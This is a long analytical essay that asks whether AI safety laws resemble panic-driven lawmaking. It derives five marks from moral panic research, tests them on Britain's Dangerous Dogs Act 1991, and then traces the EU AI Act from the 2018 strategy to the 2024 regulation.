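# Whether AI safety legislation shows the marks of panic-driven lawmaking

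## What panic-driven lawmaking is and how it can be recognised

Panic-driven lawmaking is lawmaking whose timing and content are shaped more by public alarm than by evidence about the harm. The idea comes from the sociology of moral panics, which are bursts of public alarm about a supposed threat that are out of proportion to the evidence for it. Moral panics tend to lead to new laws, and Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is the standard example. Critics say legislators wrote such laws hastily and on little evidence, made them too broad or mainly symbolic, and then had to amend them. Since 2023, several writers have made much the same complaint about artificial intelligence safety laws.

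Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, told "two cautionary tales" of AI panic in Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a review of that year's AI news. One is about the AI Act, the European Union's general AI law. The other is about SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety duties and liability for developers of very large AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Weiss-Blatt describes a pattern in which people who expect AI to destroy humanity frighten the public, the fear builds support for strict rules, and those who listened come to regret it. She blames extreme beliefs, vague drafting and a failure to weigh tradeoffs.

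Much of her evidence is that one event followed another. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, predicts a planet without humans; "next thing you know", he is addressing the US Congress and persuading the EU to bring general-purpose AI systems under its Act. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives an 80% probability of doom, then works with the state senator behind SB 1047. Alarmed people did help shape both texts, but the order of events doesn't show how much of either text their alarm explains. She also treats opposite outcomes as confirming her pattern. After the EU passed its law, a lead author said that the bar may be too high, which she counts as regret. She counts the California governor's veto of SB 1047 as backlash, though it could equally show that alarm did not prevail.

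A year and a half earlier Grady and Castro (2023), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had asked lawmakers to "hit pause" on any new rules aimed at generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music on request. Their paper, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, describes a "tech panic cycle". At first few people know about a new tool and few fear it. Then alarmists, threatened industries and journalists in search of readers increase the fear, and politicians repeat it in hearings and draft laws. As people begin to use the tool, the fear subsides and the alarmists move on to the next novelty. The historical examples are weak evidence about legislation for two reasons. Grady and Castro chose printed books, recorded sound and film, all of which outlived the fears about them, so the sample cannot show how often fears about technology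 come true. They also concede that lawmakers of the time did little to restrict these inventions, so we can learn little from them about the laws that fear produces.

Some severe critics of the AI industry, as well as opponents of regulation, talk of panic. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe an inverted moral panic. In the classical case, outside moralists denounce a marginal group. Here, they argue, the chief executives, scientists and investors of the leading laboratories spread much of the alarm themselves, because a product that might end civilisation must be powerful. Rules based on that fear, such as licensing and thresholds set by computing power, may then protect large laboratories from smaller competitors while energy use, labour and data go unregulated. Critics who call AI laws panic-driven may therefore mean either that the laws do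 too much or that they do the wrong thing.

### How alarm becomes a statute

Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) made the concept of moral panic famous. It examined Britain's outsized reaction to minor fights at seaside resorts between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In Cohen's account, a group or condition comes to be seen as a threat to society's values, the press stereotypes it, editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, and experts offer remedies. The panic then fades, sometimes after changing the law.

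Cohen called the step from outrage to legislation the appeal to the suprastructure. In Hamilton's retelling in *Moral panic revisited*, a 2005 article in the *Irish Criminal Law Journal*, people shift the blame from the culprits to those in charge, the government has to be seen to act, and a statute is the most readily available remedy. Interest groups also use the moment to obtain what they already wanted. During the 1993 trial of the two boys who murdered James Bulger, the judge referred to a horror film that one of them might have watched. David Alton, an MP whose lobby group had already been campaigning for film and video censorship, led a successful campaign for an amendment to restrict access to video films.

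Hamilton's most striking example of speed is Ireland's Proceeds of Crime Act 1996. A member of parliament introduced the bill within a week of the murder of the journalist Veronica Guerin, and parliament enacted it within five weeks. As a private member's bill, it bypassed the normal drafting process, even though it introduced civil forfeiture, an American method of seizing the proceeds of crime. John Meade, whose analysis Hamilton follows, concluded that the change may have been "somewhat disproportionate" to the threat.

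In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the description into five criteria: concern, hostility towards a group, consensus that the problem is serious, disproportion, and volatility, meaning that the alarm starts suddenly and soon ends. They observe that once people ask what is to be done, somebody almost inevitably answers that "there ought to be a law". *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) treats Cohen's British model and Goode and Ben-Yehuda's American one as separate theories, with different accounts of who drives a panic.

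The volatility of panics also explains why the laws they produce outlast them. Newspapers drop a subject within weeks, but a statute stays in force until a legislature finds the time and courage to repeal it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe the "institutional sediment" that a century of drug panics left in the United States. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, makes the same point about panics over sex offenders, which created a system of supervision and confinement that concerns for civil liberties did little to stop.

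Garland also notes that calling a reaction a moral panic has become a stock way of dismissing an opponent, and he warns against attributing to panic what were partly rational reactions to real problems. It is hard to establish that a reaction was disproportionate. In one of his examples, British politicians responded to a run of fatal shootings of young people in 2007 with talk of social collapse, and the head of London's police asked for new powers, while police figures indicated that murders and gun crime were falling. Where no such figures exist, one can still examine how people argued. Goode, defending the concept in a later article, found exaggeration, sensational anecdotes and bogus claims in the scare over LSD, and a reader of the record can look for those without settling how dangerous the drug was.

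Psychology offers another reason why demand for law can exceed what the danger warrants. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that people under strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900 should not pay as much to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss. But when the outcome arouses fear, differences in probability change behaviour far less than the standard theory predicts. According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, people may value removing two risks almost equally even when one is twenty times as likely as the other. Governments make the same mistake, partly because they answer to people who make it and partly because they have their own bias towards acting.

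Neglect of probability can also lead people to ignore real risks, and Sunstein was not arguing for inaction. He thought a government could use the same psychology to draw attention to dangers that deserve it. He also made an exception for situations in which nobody can assign a probability, where people might do well to plan for the worst case. The dispute over acting on risks that have not yet occurred is partly about whether advanced AI is such a situation.

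### A test on dogs

Hunter and Brisbin (2007), in *Panic Policy Making*, combined this sociology and psychology into a framework and applied it to dog breed bans in Canada and the United States. They define panic policymaking as the "speedy creation" of new laws, regulations or duties amid "sudden, unreasoning, and excessive fear and anger". It begins with an injurious event, either a real attack or a danger that an official has exaggerated. The media portray the event as a catastrophe with a single, simple cause. A small group of leaders, anxious not to look slow, adopts the first familiar remedy and considers few alternatives. Since nobody has planned for staff or money, the policy is often merely symbolic. Its opponents, excluded at the start, later challenge it in court.

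Ontario's pit bull ban comes closest to fitting the framework. In August 2004 police in Toronto fired more than a dozen bullets to kill two pit bulls that had turned on the man walking them. By the end of the month the province's attorney general, Michael Bryant, had decided on a ban, and he had a bill ready in late October. When a reporter showed him photographs of dogs, he could not pick out the pit bull. Most of the 106 witnesses or groups of witnesses at the hearings opposed the bill, but the governing party used its majority to pass it. Yet Hunter and Brisbin found no evidence that the public had panicked. Opposition politicians thought the government had manufactured the issue to distract from its other troubles.

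The remaining cases fit worse. In New Brunswick, three Rottweilers killed a four-year-old boy in 2003. The government and the press steered discussion towards the supervision of children and dogs, a closely divided legislature heard from veterinarians and breeders, and the member who had proposed a ban agreed to drop it. In Guysborough County, Nova Scotia, there was no trigger event. One local leader, who according to confidential interviews may have been afraid of large dogs, got a ban passed in 1995 with hardly any press coverage, and most residents did not know about it. In Wheeling, West Virginia, a loose Rottweiler knocked a woman down and a pit bull mix killed a pet rabbit. There was no outcry and the local newspaper argued against a breed law, but the council adopted one in January 2006. One of its sponsors was planning to run for mayor as tough on crime.

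Hunter and Brisbin concluded that their own framework was "too simplistic" because it gave too much weight to the media and the public's fears, and too little to one or two officials with a private worry or an election to win. Their survey of about 2,100 people supports this conclusion. Only about 15% strongly supported breed bans and 31% were undecided, so the public would tolerate a ban without demanding one. The survey used a panel of internet users in 2006, years after many of the bans, and cannot show what people felt when their own town voted. The case studies still count against the framework, because some places passed bad dog laws without any panic, and a child's death did not lead to a ban where leaders stayed calm.

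### The five marks

This literature yields five features of panic-driven lawmaking that a reader can check for in a law's public record without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

| Mark | What it means | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | Legislators act before they have had time to examine the problem | Days to enactment, counted both from the trigger event (the incident or news story after which people demand a law) and from the bill's introduction |
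| Thin evidence | Legislators know little about how common the harm is or whether the remedy works | The studies, figures and alternatives cited in the official record, including any impact assessment (the official study of the problem, the options and their costs) |
| Overbreadth | The law reaches conduct or people with little connection to the harm | Whom the law covers beyond the sources of the harm, and which sources it misses |
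| Symbolism | The law shows that something is being done but has little means of reducing the harm | Penalties, the body responsible for enforcement, its staff and money, and the cases it brings |
| Later repair | The legislature amends or repeals the law because it proved faulty | What changed, when and for what reason; changes due to lobbying, a new government or new technology do not count |

Each of them can mislead. Speed is the easiest to measure and perhaps the least informative. A government may have drafted a sound bill years before a disaster wins it the votes to pass. Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an essay in *The New Republic*, points out that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases in which things went wrong, so a vivid event can correct earlier neglect. A slow law can also rest on fear throughout. Wheeling's council had considered a similar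 ordinance in 2004 and set it aside, and when it returned to the subject nineteen people testified, most of them against singling out breeds. Measured speed also depends on the starting date. When a technology arrives through a series of product launches and open letters, critics and defenders will pick different trigger events, so it is useful to give the number of days from the bill's introduction as well.

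A long legislative record doesn't prove that evidence guided the decision. Ontario held four days of hearings on its pit bull ban after the government had already made up its mind. By contrast, Winnipeg, which adopted Canada's first breed ban in 1990, had recorded 28 serious biting incidents by pit bull types in a single year, and officials had considered higher licence fees and dangerous-dog rules before rejecting them. Ontario later borrowed Winnipeg's definition of a pit bull but left out the sections on licensing and owners' responsibility. Both bans may have been mistaken, but Winnipeg had examined its problem. Sunstein's work suggests checking whether legislators discussed how likely the harm was or only how dreadful it was. For a new kind of harm, though, the record may contain little evidence because little exists yet, even if legislators were careful.

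An overbroad law often also misses cases it should cover. The mother of a girl killed by a Bull Mastiff opposed the Ontario ban, which did not cover that breed, and told legislators that it would not have protected her daughter. Vague terms make matters worse. When Guysborough tried to remove an old dog called Zeus, a judge held in 2006 that there was no such breed as a pit bull terrier, no blood test to identify one, and therefore no way to prove the offence. He also called the by-law vague and overreaching. Luccioni and LaCroix argue similarly that "AI" covers chatbots, climate models and machines that do not exist, and they infer that policy to govern "AI" will necessarily fail. That inference is too strong, since a statute can define its own terms or list the uses it covers, but the definition is still the right place to look for overbreadth. A widespread harm needs a broad law, so breadth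 counts as a mark of panic only when one can name the people the law catches for no good reason.

One sign that a law is symbolic is a gap between its penalties and the means to impose them. Wheeling threatened fines of up to $1,500 and thirty days in jail, but the city had no animal shelter of its own and county officials publicly refused to enforce the ordinance. A recent law is harder to judge, because its enforcement body may still be hiring and an absence of prosecutions may mean that people are complying.

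Later repair is the sign that needs the most care, because legislatures eventually amend most large statutes, and the reason for the change matters. Sherwood Park, Alberta, repealed its breed rules in 2006 because officials had decided that upbringing, not breed, determines a dog's temperament. They thereby admitted that the rules were faulty. The reason is harder to judge when an industry asks for relief, because industries call laws unworkable whether or not they are. The test is then whether the defect would exist even if the industry had not complained. A long period without repair does not prove that a law is good, either. Guysborough's ban stood for eleven years before a judge found fault with it. Most of the county's residents did not know of the ban, and the council's 2004 amendment only added Rottweilers to the banned breeds.

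### Marks and causes

A law can have these marks without panic having caused it, but people who make the charge tend to infer panic from the marks. Guysborough's ban was overbroad and rested on thin evidence, yet panic didn't cause it. Ambition, lobbying, ideology and poor drafting also produce bad statutes. Garland relays the criminologist Paul Rock's complaint that studies of moral panic often fail to show that the anxieties they invoke existed, or that those anxieties caused the reaction. That complaint applies fully to the charge of panic-driven lawmaking.

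Showing causation requires a different kind of evidence. The drafting history helps most, because it shows which clauses predate the alarm and which were added after it. Neighbouring states are also a useful comparison. If one went through the same alarm and passed nothing, or passed much the same law in a calm year, alarm explains less than it seemed to. What officials say about their own motives is weak evidence either way. Nearly all the municipal officials who answered Hunter and Brisbin said that their bans met a public demand, including some in places where no attack had occurred.

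The charge must also be open to refutation, which it is not if a fast law counts as proof of panic and a slow one is explained away. It should count against the charge if a draft older than the alarm already contained the disputed provisions, or if the record shows that legislators estimated likelihood as well as severity, costed other options and rejected the most extreme demands made at the height of the fear. It would also count against the charge if the enforcing body had staff and money from the start, or if later amendments responded to lobbying or a new technology rather than fixing defects in the original text. A clause would be strong evidence of panic if it entered a bill days after a news story, with no study behind it, and the legislature later removed it as unworkable. A long statute may contain one such clause among a hundred that officials prepared over years, in which case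 the charge holds only for that clause.

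## The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 as the standard example

The Dangerous Dogs Act has ten sections, and the charge of panic fits some of them much better than others. Critics usually have section 1 in mind, which bans certain types of dog whatever the individual animal has done. Even severe critics of the Act would keep section 3, which makes it an offence to let a dog of any breed get dangerously out of control.

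### Sixty-eight days

On 18 May 1991 a pit bull terrier savaged a six-year-old girl. According to Allcock and Campbell's *The UK Dangerous Dogs Act* (2021), the public outcry led to a bill that passed the House of Commons in a single day. Kenneth Baker, the home secretary, promised to "rid the country of the menace of these fighting dogs". Forster's *The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2021) dates the motion limiting debating time in the Commons to 10 June. The bill received Royal Assent on 25 July, 68 days after the attack and 45 days after that motion.

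How quickly the law was passed depends on which event is treated as the trigger. Hallsworth (2011), in *Then they came for the dogs!*, starts from three widely reported attacks. Two Rottweilers killed an eleven-year-old in 1990, and two non-fatal attacks in 1991 were attributed to pit bulls. Counted from the death, the law took more than six months. Parliament had already passed a Dangerous Dogs Act in 1989 to deal with owners who ignored court orders to control their dogs. The 1991 Act was new in banning whole types of dog, rather than addressing only the conduct of particular dogs and owners.

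Hallsworth is a criminologist, but on this subject he writes as a polemicist. He calls the Act an attempt at "canine genocide" and compares pit bulls with the Jews in Nazi Germany. The facts he collects are still useful. He says ministers took six weeks to create the law and get it through Parliament, which is about right for the parliamentary stages but leaves out the weeks of drafting.

Hallsworth's most damaging criticism concerns the evidence. Baker recalled in his memoirs that an unnamed dog expert had "reliably informed" him that "all Pit Bulls invariably go mad". According to Hallsworth, nobody gave Parliament any evidence that the country had a problem that needed an immediate new law, or that the existing rules had failed. The second complaint goes too far, because the main existing law, the Dogs Act 1871, provided only civil sanctions. There was a reasonable case for a new criminal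 offence whatever one thought of pit bulls, and section 3 created one. The case for section 1 depended on a claim about the nature of certain dogs, and Baker seems to have had little more than his expert's word for it.

### How the ban worked

The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* named two types, the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa, and let the minister add any type that appeared to him to have the characteristics of a dog bred for fighting. He added two more, the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Braziliero, on 12 August 1991, the day the Act came fully into force. From then on nobody could breed, sell, give away or abandon a dog of these types, or take one out in public without a muzzle and a lead. From 30 November, keeping one without an exemption carried a sentence of up to six months in prison. Owners who had their dogs put down before that date could claim compensation. Others obtained exemptions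 for some 5,200 dogs. No younger dog could join the register of exempt dogs, so officials expected it to close when the last of these animals died.

Two further rules made the ban harsh. Section 5 reversed the burden of proof, so if the prosecution alleged that a dog belonged to a banned type, the court had to presume that it did unless the owner proved otherwise. Under section 4, a court that convicted someone of a section 1 offence had to order the dog's destruction, however gentle the animal was. The same rule applied to a dog of any breed that had injured someone while out of control.

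It was hard to prove whether a dog was a pit bull, because the breed is not recognised in Britain. Assessors compare the dog's body with a standard that American breeders published in 1977. Only ten of the standard's 100 points are for attitude and behaviour, and assessors ignore parentage and DNA. Under official guidance, a dog need only have a "substantial number" of pit bull characteristics. The RSPCA, the main animal welfare charity, has described three litters born to banned dogs in its care. In two of them no puppy grew up to be of a banned type, and in the third only half did. Allcock and Campbell found a case from 1993 in which a single police officer testified that a dog had the traits of a pit bull, and one from 1994 in which each side called one witness and the two disagreed. Neither owner could disprove the allegation, and both dogs died.

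The Act also, oddly, places fewer checks on its harsher power than on its milder one. Under section 1, a minister can ban a type of dog outright without consulting anyone, and the order stands unless one of the Houses of Parliament votes to annul it. Under section 2, a minister can require muzzles and leads for other types that present a serious danger, but must first consult bodies with knowledge of animal welfare, veterinary science and dog breeds, and both Houses must approve the order. Thirty years on, according to Allcock and Campbell, no minister had ever used section 2.

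### Whether the ban reduced bites

Doctors at one Scottish accident and emergency department were the first to look for an effect. They recorded 134 consecutive bites by mammals, including humans, before the Act came into force, and another 134 two years later. Dogs caused 73.9% of the first group and 73.1% of the second, and bites made up about 1.2% of the department's attendances in both periods. Alsatians and mongrels were the dogs most often involved. The study was small enough to have missed a modest effect, and two years was a short time, since thousands of exempted pit bulls were still alive. But the dangerous breeds caused only a small proportion of the injuries, so even a perfectly enforced ban could hardly have reduced the total.

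Later work abroad gave similar results. In Aragon, Spain, the supposedly dangerous breeds caused 2.4% of reported bites before a 1999 breed law and 3.5% afterwards, according to a newsletter hosted by ICMA, an association of city managers. Maria Kaspersson concluded in a 2008 review of research on dog bites, which Hallsworth quotes at length, that pit bulls were certainly dangerous but their bites were no worse than those of many legal breeds, such as the Rottweiler. She also found that pit bulls were neither the most frequent biters nor the most aggressive dogs. In her view, a breed ban "gives the illusion of tackling a problem".

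These studies show that banned types cause few of the bites. They are much weaker evidence that a banned dog is no more dangerous than another dog, because that comparison requires the numbers of both dogs and bites for each type. Nobody in Britain has reliable figures for either. The data don't support Allcock and Campbell's claim that research has "consistently" shown the risk to be the same.

The same gap weakens the government's case. *Controlling dangerous dogs* (2018), a report by MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, sets out the evidence that Defra, the environment department, relied on. In 468 cases in 2015–16, London's Metropolitan Police seized a dog that was dangerously out of control. Pit bulls accounted for 19.3% of these cases, ahead of the legal Staffordshire bull terrier at 17.6%. Pit bull types had also been involved in six of the 31 fatal attacks since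 2005. Defra argued that these numbers were striking for such a small population of dogs, but the RSPCA replied that nobody knew how large that population was.

Defra's argument is the stronger one, up to a point. Pit bulls could be no worse than average only if they made up something like a fifth of London's dogs, which is very hard to believe. But police may be more likely to seize a dog after an incident if it looks like a pit bull. And someone who keeps an illegal fighting dog is unlikely to be a typical owner, so we cannot tell from the figures whether the dogs or their owners account for the difference.

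A research review that Defra paid for in 2009 found too little evidence to say whether breed was a risk factor for attacks on people. Officials told the committee that there had been fresh evidence since then, but had to admit, when MPs asked for it, that there had been no further reviews or formal studies. The committee found "a disturbing disregard for evidence-based policy-making". Thin evidence is harder to excuse than the first mark, haste, which can be put down to the pressure of events in 1991, because ministers had 27 years to gather more.

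The committee's own reasoning had a weakness. It took the rise in hospital admissions for dog attacks, from 4,110 in 2005 to 7,461 in 2017, as a clear sign that the law was failing. A Defra official replied that nobody knew what would have happened without the law. The MPs were unconvinced, but the official was right about section 1, because a rise in attacks, most of them by legal breeds, is little evidence of how many attacks by banned dogs the ban prevented. The committee recommended an independent review of the evidence rather than immediate repeal, which it thought would be irresponsible without other safeguards.

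### Too broad and too narrow at once

Allcock and Campbell collected 99 appeal and High Court cases from 1992 to 2019 from three legal databases to see whom section 1 applies to. They recorded each outcome and judged it by four principles borrowed from medical ethics (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice). In 24 cases the dog belonged to a banned type and nobody had shown it to be out of control. The dog had been out of control in another 68 cases, 60 involving legal breeds and eight involving banned types. In the remaining seven the breed could not be identified.

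Three-quarters of the 24 dogs that had done nothing dangerous died. Some died for trivial reasons. One owner had briefly let the dog's insurance lapse, and another had left the dog unmuzzled in a car, which the court counted as a public place. Two dogs died because the Act forbids transferring a banned dog to a new owner. One belonged to a man who was emigrating and could not take it with him, and the other was a stray that nobody was allowed to adopt. Battersea Dogs & Cats Home, a rescue charity, has said that it could have rehomed more than 70% of the banned pit bull types it had to put down.

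People appeal when the facts are doubtful or the stakes are high, so the 99 appeal cases cannot show how magistrates usually decide. Allcock and Campbell also suspect judges of bias, because all eight of the banned dogs that had been out of control died, while courts spared some legal dogs that had attacked children. Eight cases are too few to establish bias. The study does establish that the law repeatedly led to harmless dogs being killed for reasons unrelated to safety.

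Figures from outside the courts suggest the same. One expert who assessed 198 alleged pit bulls between 2007 and 2018 found that only 13% of the cases also involved a charge of being dangerously out of control. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee cited this alongside a figure from London, where only 56 of the 1,031 dogs police seized in 2016–17 were both of a banned type and out of control. The London figure is less useful because the total includes legal dogs.

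The Act's omissions are at least as serious. The only fatal attack among Hallsworth's three was by Rottweilers, which the Act has never banned. About 80% of the out-of-control incidents in the Metropolitan Police figures involved legal dogs, and vets told the MPs that a large mastiff or Rottweiler could do as much damage as a pit bull. The original section 3 covered only public places and private places where the dog was not allowed to be, but most fatal attacks happen in the home. Researchers at the University of Lincoln suspected that the ban might even add to the danger, because a list of "dangerous" dogs implies that the rest are safe and may make owners less careful.

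The law is plainly overbroad, but whether it is symbolic is harder to judge. Police had around 1,000 dogs killed under it within five years, so it was not merely symbolic. *Responses to the issue of status dogs* (Harding, 2022) cites a finding that enforcement in the 1990s was "patchy", but police later resumed serious enforcement, and a special unit in London was spending about £3 million a year on keeping seized dogs. The weakness of section 1 is that this substantial enforcement addresses only a small part of the harm. Ministers have also defended the section partly because it reassures the public. Lord Gardiner, the minister responsible in 2018, asked the committee to imagine the public's reaction if he lifted the ban and deaths then rose.

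### Two repairs and an extension

Parliament first repaired the Act in 1997, after the case of a pit bull called Dempsey drew attention to how little discretion magistrates had. A court had ordered the dog's destruction in 1992, and another court reversed the order three years later. The 1997 amendment let courts spare a dog that was no danger to the public. It also let them make a contingent destruction order, under which the dog lives as long as its owner keeps to conditions such as neutering, insurance, a muzzle and a lead. Parliament also reopened the register to younger dogs, which is why it still held 3,514 pit bull types in May 2018. This was later repair in the full sense, since Parliament withdrew a rule because of its effects. The reversed burden of proof stayed, but it mattered less once an owner could save a dog by showing that it was harmless. Allcock and Campbell found no later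 appeals that depended on a dog's breed.

In a 2007 newspaper article, Baker complained of the "watering down" of his Act and maintained that it had saved people from being mauled to death. But Forster's *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) cites a 2008 case in which the court called the Act "a notoriously ill-conceived statute".

The 2014 amendments were only partly repairs. They fixed a gap that had let owners escape liability in cases in 1993 and 2003 by extending section 3 to private property in England and Wales, as Scotland had done in 2010. They also covered attacks on assistance dogs and raised the maximum sentence to five years where a dog injured someone and fourteen where it killed. The tougher sentences reflect a change of policy and don't prove that the original text was defective. The procedure was very different from that of 1991. Defra had consulted on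 irresponsible ownership in 2012. When MPs debated the penalties in committee in July 2013, the minister agreed to consult again, according to the official notes in *Part 7* (2014), and the department published a summary of the replies that October. But ministers did not change the list of banned types.

After an XL Bully, a large, heavily built type of bulldog, attacked an eleven-year-old girl and further attacks followed, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in September 2023 that he would ban the type. The government added the XL Bully to the list of banned types under section 1 of the Act, which requires no consultation. The first restrictions took effect on 31 December, 107 days after the announcement. *Dangerous Dogs* (Weir, 2024) describes both the Act and this ban as reactive.

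The case for acting was stronger than in 1991, because XL Bullies had caused about half of the deaths from dog attacks in the previous three years. But knowledge of the problem was still poor. The Animal Sentience Committee's *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act* (2025), a report from an official advisory body, notes that Defra first estimated that there were 10,000 of these dogs in the country, but more than 50,000 ended up on the register. Police chiefs expected kennelling and vets' bills to pass £25 million in a year, a rise of 500%. Everyone the committee consulted agreed that data on dog bites were badly lacking, since nobody has to report or record them. A taskforce that might have improved the data had stagnated. The committee thought that the time ministers took to add the XL Bully to the list had made matters worse for the dogs, and it did not complain of haste.

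David Ryan, an expert on dog behaviour, told MPs in 2018 that anyone who started adding breeds and their crosses to the list "would never stop". Other witnesses warned that people who wanted a fierce dog could switch to a legal cross. The rise of the XL Bully fits that prediction, although the dog could have become fashionable without a ban on pit bulls.

### By what standard the Act failed

In *Assessing the Dangerous Dogs Act* (2000), Baldwin, Hood and Rothstein asked when one can say a regulatory law has failed, and took their tests from the government's own Better Regulation Taskforce. They called it "a truth universally acknowledged" that the Act was a cardinal example of poor regulation. The phrase comes from the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, where Jane Austen makes fun of a widely accepted opinion, so they may well have meant to tease the consensus as well as the Act. Allcock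 and Campbell, however, cite the remark as straightforward criticism.

Whether the Act worked depends on its goal. If the purpose was fewer dog bites, there is no sign that the Act achieved it. But its opening words give a narrower aim, to stop people from keeping "types bred for fighting". The Japanese tosa and the Fila Braziliero hardly exist in Britain, where the 2018 register had three tosas and no Filas, though they might never have caught on anyway. Pit bulls survived the ban, but the police believe that the traditional fighting lines have become diluted. Giving evidence to a House of Commons committee in 2018, Deputy Chief Constable Pritchard called the Act "partially effective" and credited it with changing the behaviour of criminals who kept dogs for status. He considered section 3 workable, but said that the police would like to move away from a specific list.

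Some philosophers also think the critics overstate their case. Rebecca Brown, on Oxford's *Practical Ethics* blog, questions the common claim that there is no evidence for breed-based rules. She quotes the RSPCA itself as saying that some types of dog inherit behaviour that makes aggression more likely, and that a powerful dog does more damage if it persists in an attack. A government may reasonably treat a rare event differently if it is much worse when it happens. However, that argument would justify banning the most powerful dogs, and the 1991 Act's list was not a list of the most powerful dogs.

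A plainer reason the ban has lasted is that repealing it is politically risky. Faunalytics' *‘Dangerous’ Dogs*, a summary of a law article on the subject, lists among the grounds for keeping the ban the lack of a feasible substitute and the difficulty of changing public and media opinion. Lord Gardiner's question to the committee was an honest statement of the politician's difficulty. If he repealed the ban, he would be blamed for the next death, and nobody would thank him for the harmless dogs he had saved.

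### Britain and Germany compared

Critics call the Act a knee-jerk reaction. Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?*, thought this was only half the explanation. They compared dog policies in several Western European states and found that even a single dog bite can present a government with a "forced choice", in which doing nothing is no longer a real option, but only under certain political conditions. The simple theory of panic cannot explain why the death of a child in New Brunswick in 2003 led to no ban, and this qualification helps to.

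Lodge and Hood then examined Britain and Germany and found that, although a crisis of this sort may temporarily remove the usual obstacles to legislation, institutions still shape what a government does with the opportunity. The outcomes support this. In Britain, one minister with a Commons majority and opposition support obtained a national statute in a matter of weeks. No court could strike it down, and judges had to apply a law they thought badly made until Parliament changed it. Germany ended up with a patchwork of dog laws, and some of the provisions proved unconstitutional. German lawmakers had also worked under extreme media pressure, and with poor data. The pressure can explain why both countries legislated, but not why their laws were so different or why the faults came to light in different ways.

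### How typical the Act is

Other hurried laws share some of its features. Ohio's 1987 dog law began as an emergency measure after a series of attacks, and its first draft covered all dogs according to their behaviour. Legislators then amended the bill to declare pit bulls, the only breed it names, vicious regardless of behaviour. The suspect clause is easy to isolate because a workable draft existed without it. Hunter and Brisbin's North American evidence agrees with Hallsworth's account of Britain on one point, that people supported breed bans partly because they feared the dogs' owners, whom they associated with crime, as well as the dogs.

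Hasty laws on other subjects resemble the Dangerous Dogs Act less closely, and they are not always badly targeted. Ireland's Proceeds of Crime Act was passed even faster, but critics objected that it might go too far, not that it aimed at the wrong target.

The Dangerous Dogs Act cannot show how often haste leads to bad law. *Risk, Regulation and Crisis* (2011), a comparison of how several countries responded to food scandals, observes that scholars of regulation often assume a direct link between public pressure and what regulators do. The choice of examples encourages this assumption. Commentators remember the Act because it went wrong, and they would have no reason to write about a law that Parliament rushed through without ill effects. The Act is a good guide to how the five marks look together. But anyone who cites it to argue that an AI law must be bad because legislators made it quickly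 is generalising from a case that became famous because it failed.

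## The EU AI Act from the 2018 strategy to the 2024 law

The AI Act contains two sets of rules that the European Union made at very different speeds, so the charge of panic may hold for one set but not the other. The rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, began with a strategy of April 2018 and took more than six years to become law. The rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, took their final form in about a year, and negotiators changed the most disputed number in them by a factor of ten in the last fortnight.

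The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, each adopt a position. They then negotiate a common text in closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues. The Council's presidency rotates between countries every six months, and the country holding it drafts the Council's compromises.

### Three years before a proposal

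Public alarm played a part at the beginning. Smuha and Yeung's *The European Union's AI Act* describes a "tech-lash" against the industry from 2015 onwards and gives particular weight to the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a consultancy allegedly manipulated voters through targeted political messages. Yeung sat on the Commission's expert group on AI, and Smuha coordinated it until July 2019. In April 2018, soon after the scandal, the Commission published a strategy and resisted calls for legislation, which suggests that alarm did not drive the law. Its General Data Protection Regulation was only just taking effect, and it could hardly declare that law outdated in the same spring.

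The strategy was at least as much about competition as about danger. The Commission wanted Europe to catch up with the United States and China, and it hoped to sell AI with "European values" as a distinct brand. It appointed 52 experts, about half of them from industry, to write voluntary ethical guidelines for companies. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the experts revised their draft in response to more than 500 submissions, and over 350 organisations then tested the accompanying checklist.

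In June 2019 the experts went beyond voluntary ethics and recommended binding rules graded by risk. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become president of the Commission, promised legislation on AI. Smuha and Yeung say we will never know whether the recommendation prompted the promise. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper with a blueprint for the law and opened a public consultation that ran until June. It published its proposal on 21 April 2021, almost exactly three years after the strategy.

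The Council and Parliament took another three years. The Council of the EU's first compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), has a covering note that lists eight meetings of the responsible working party between July and November 2021. Eighteen governments had also sent drafting suggestions. The final regulation is dated 13 June 2024, 1,149 days after the proposal, whereas the Dangerous Dogs Act took 45 days from the first Commons motion to Royal Assent.

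### The risk tiers

The Act sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, including manipulating people against their will, exploiting their vulnerabilities and, in most cases, recognising emotions at work or in school. The next tier is high-risk systems. These are either safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, or systems for listed uses in eight areas, including policing, migration, education and employment. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A third group, including deepfakes and systems that talk to people, is subject to disclosure rules. Most other systems have no new duties. Lawmakers added the tier for general-purpose models later.

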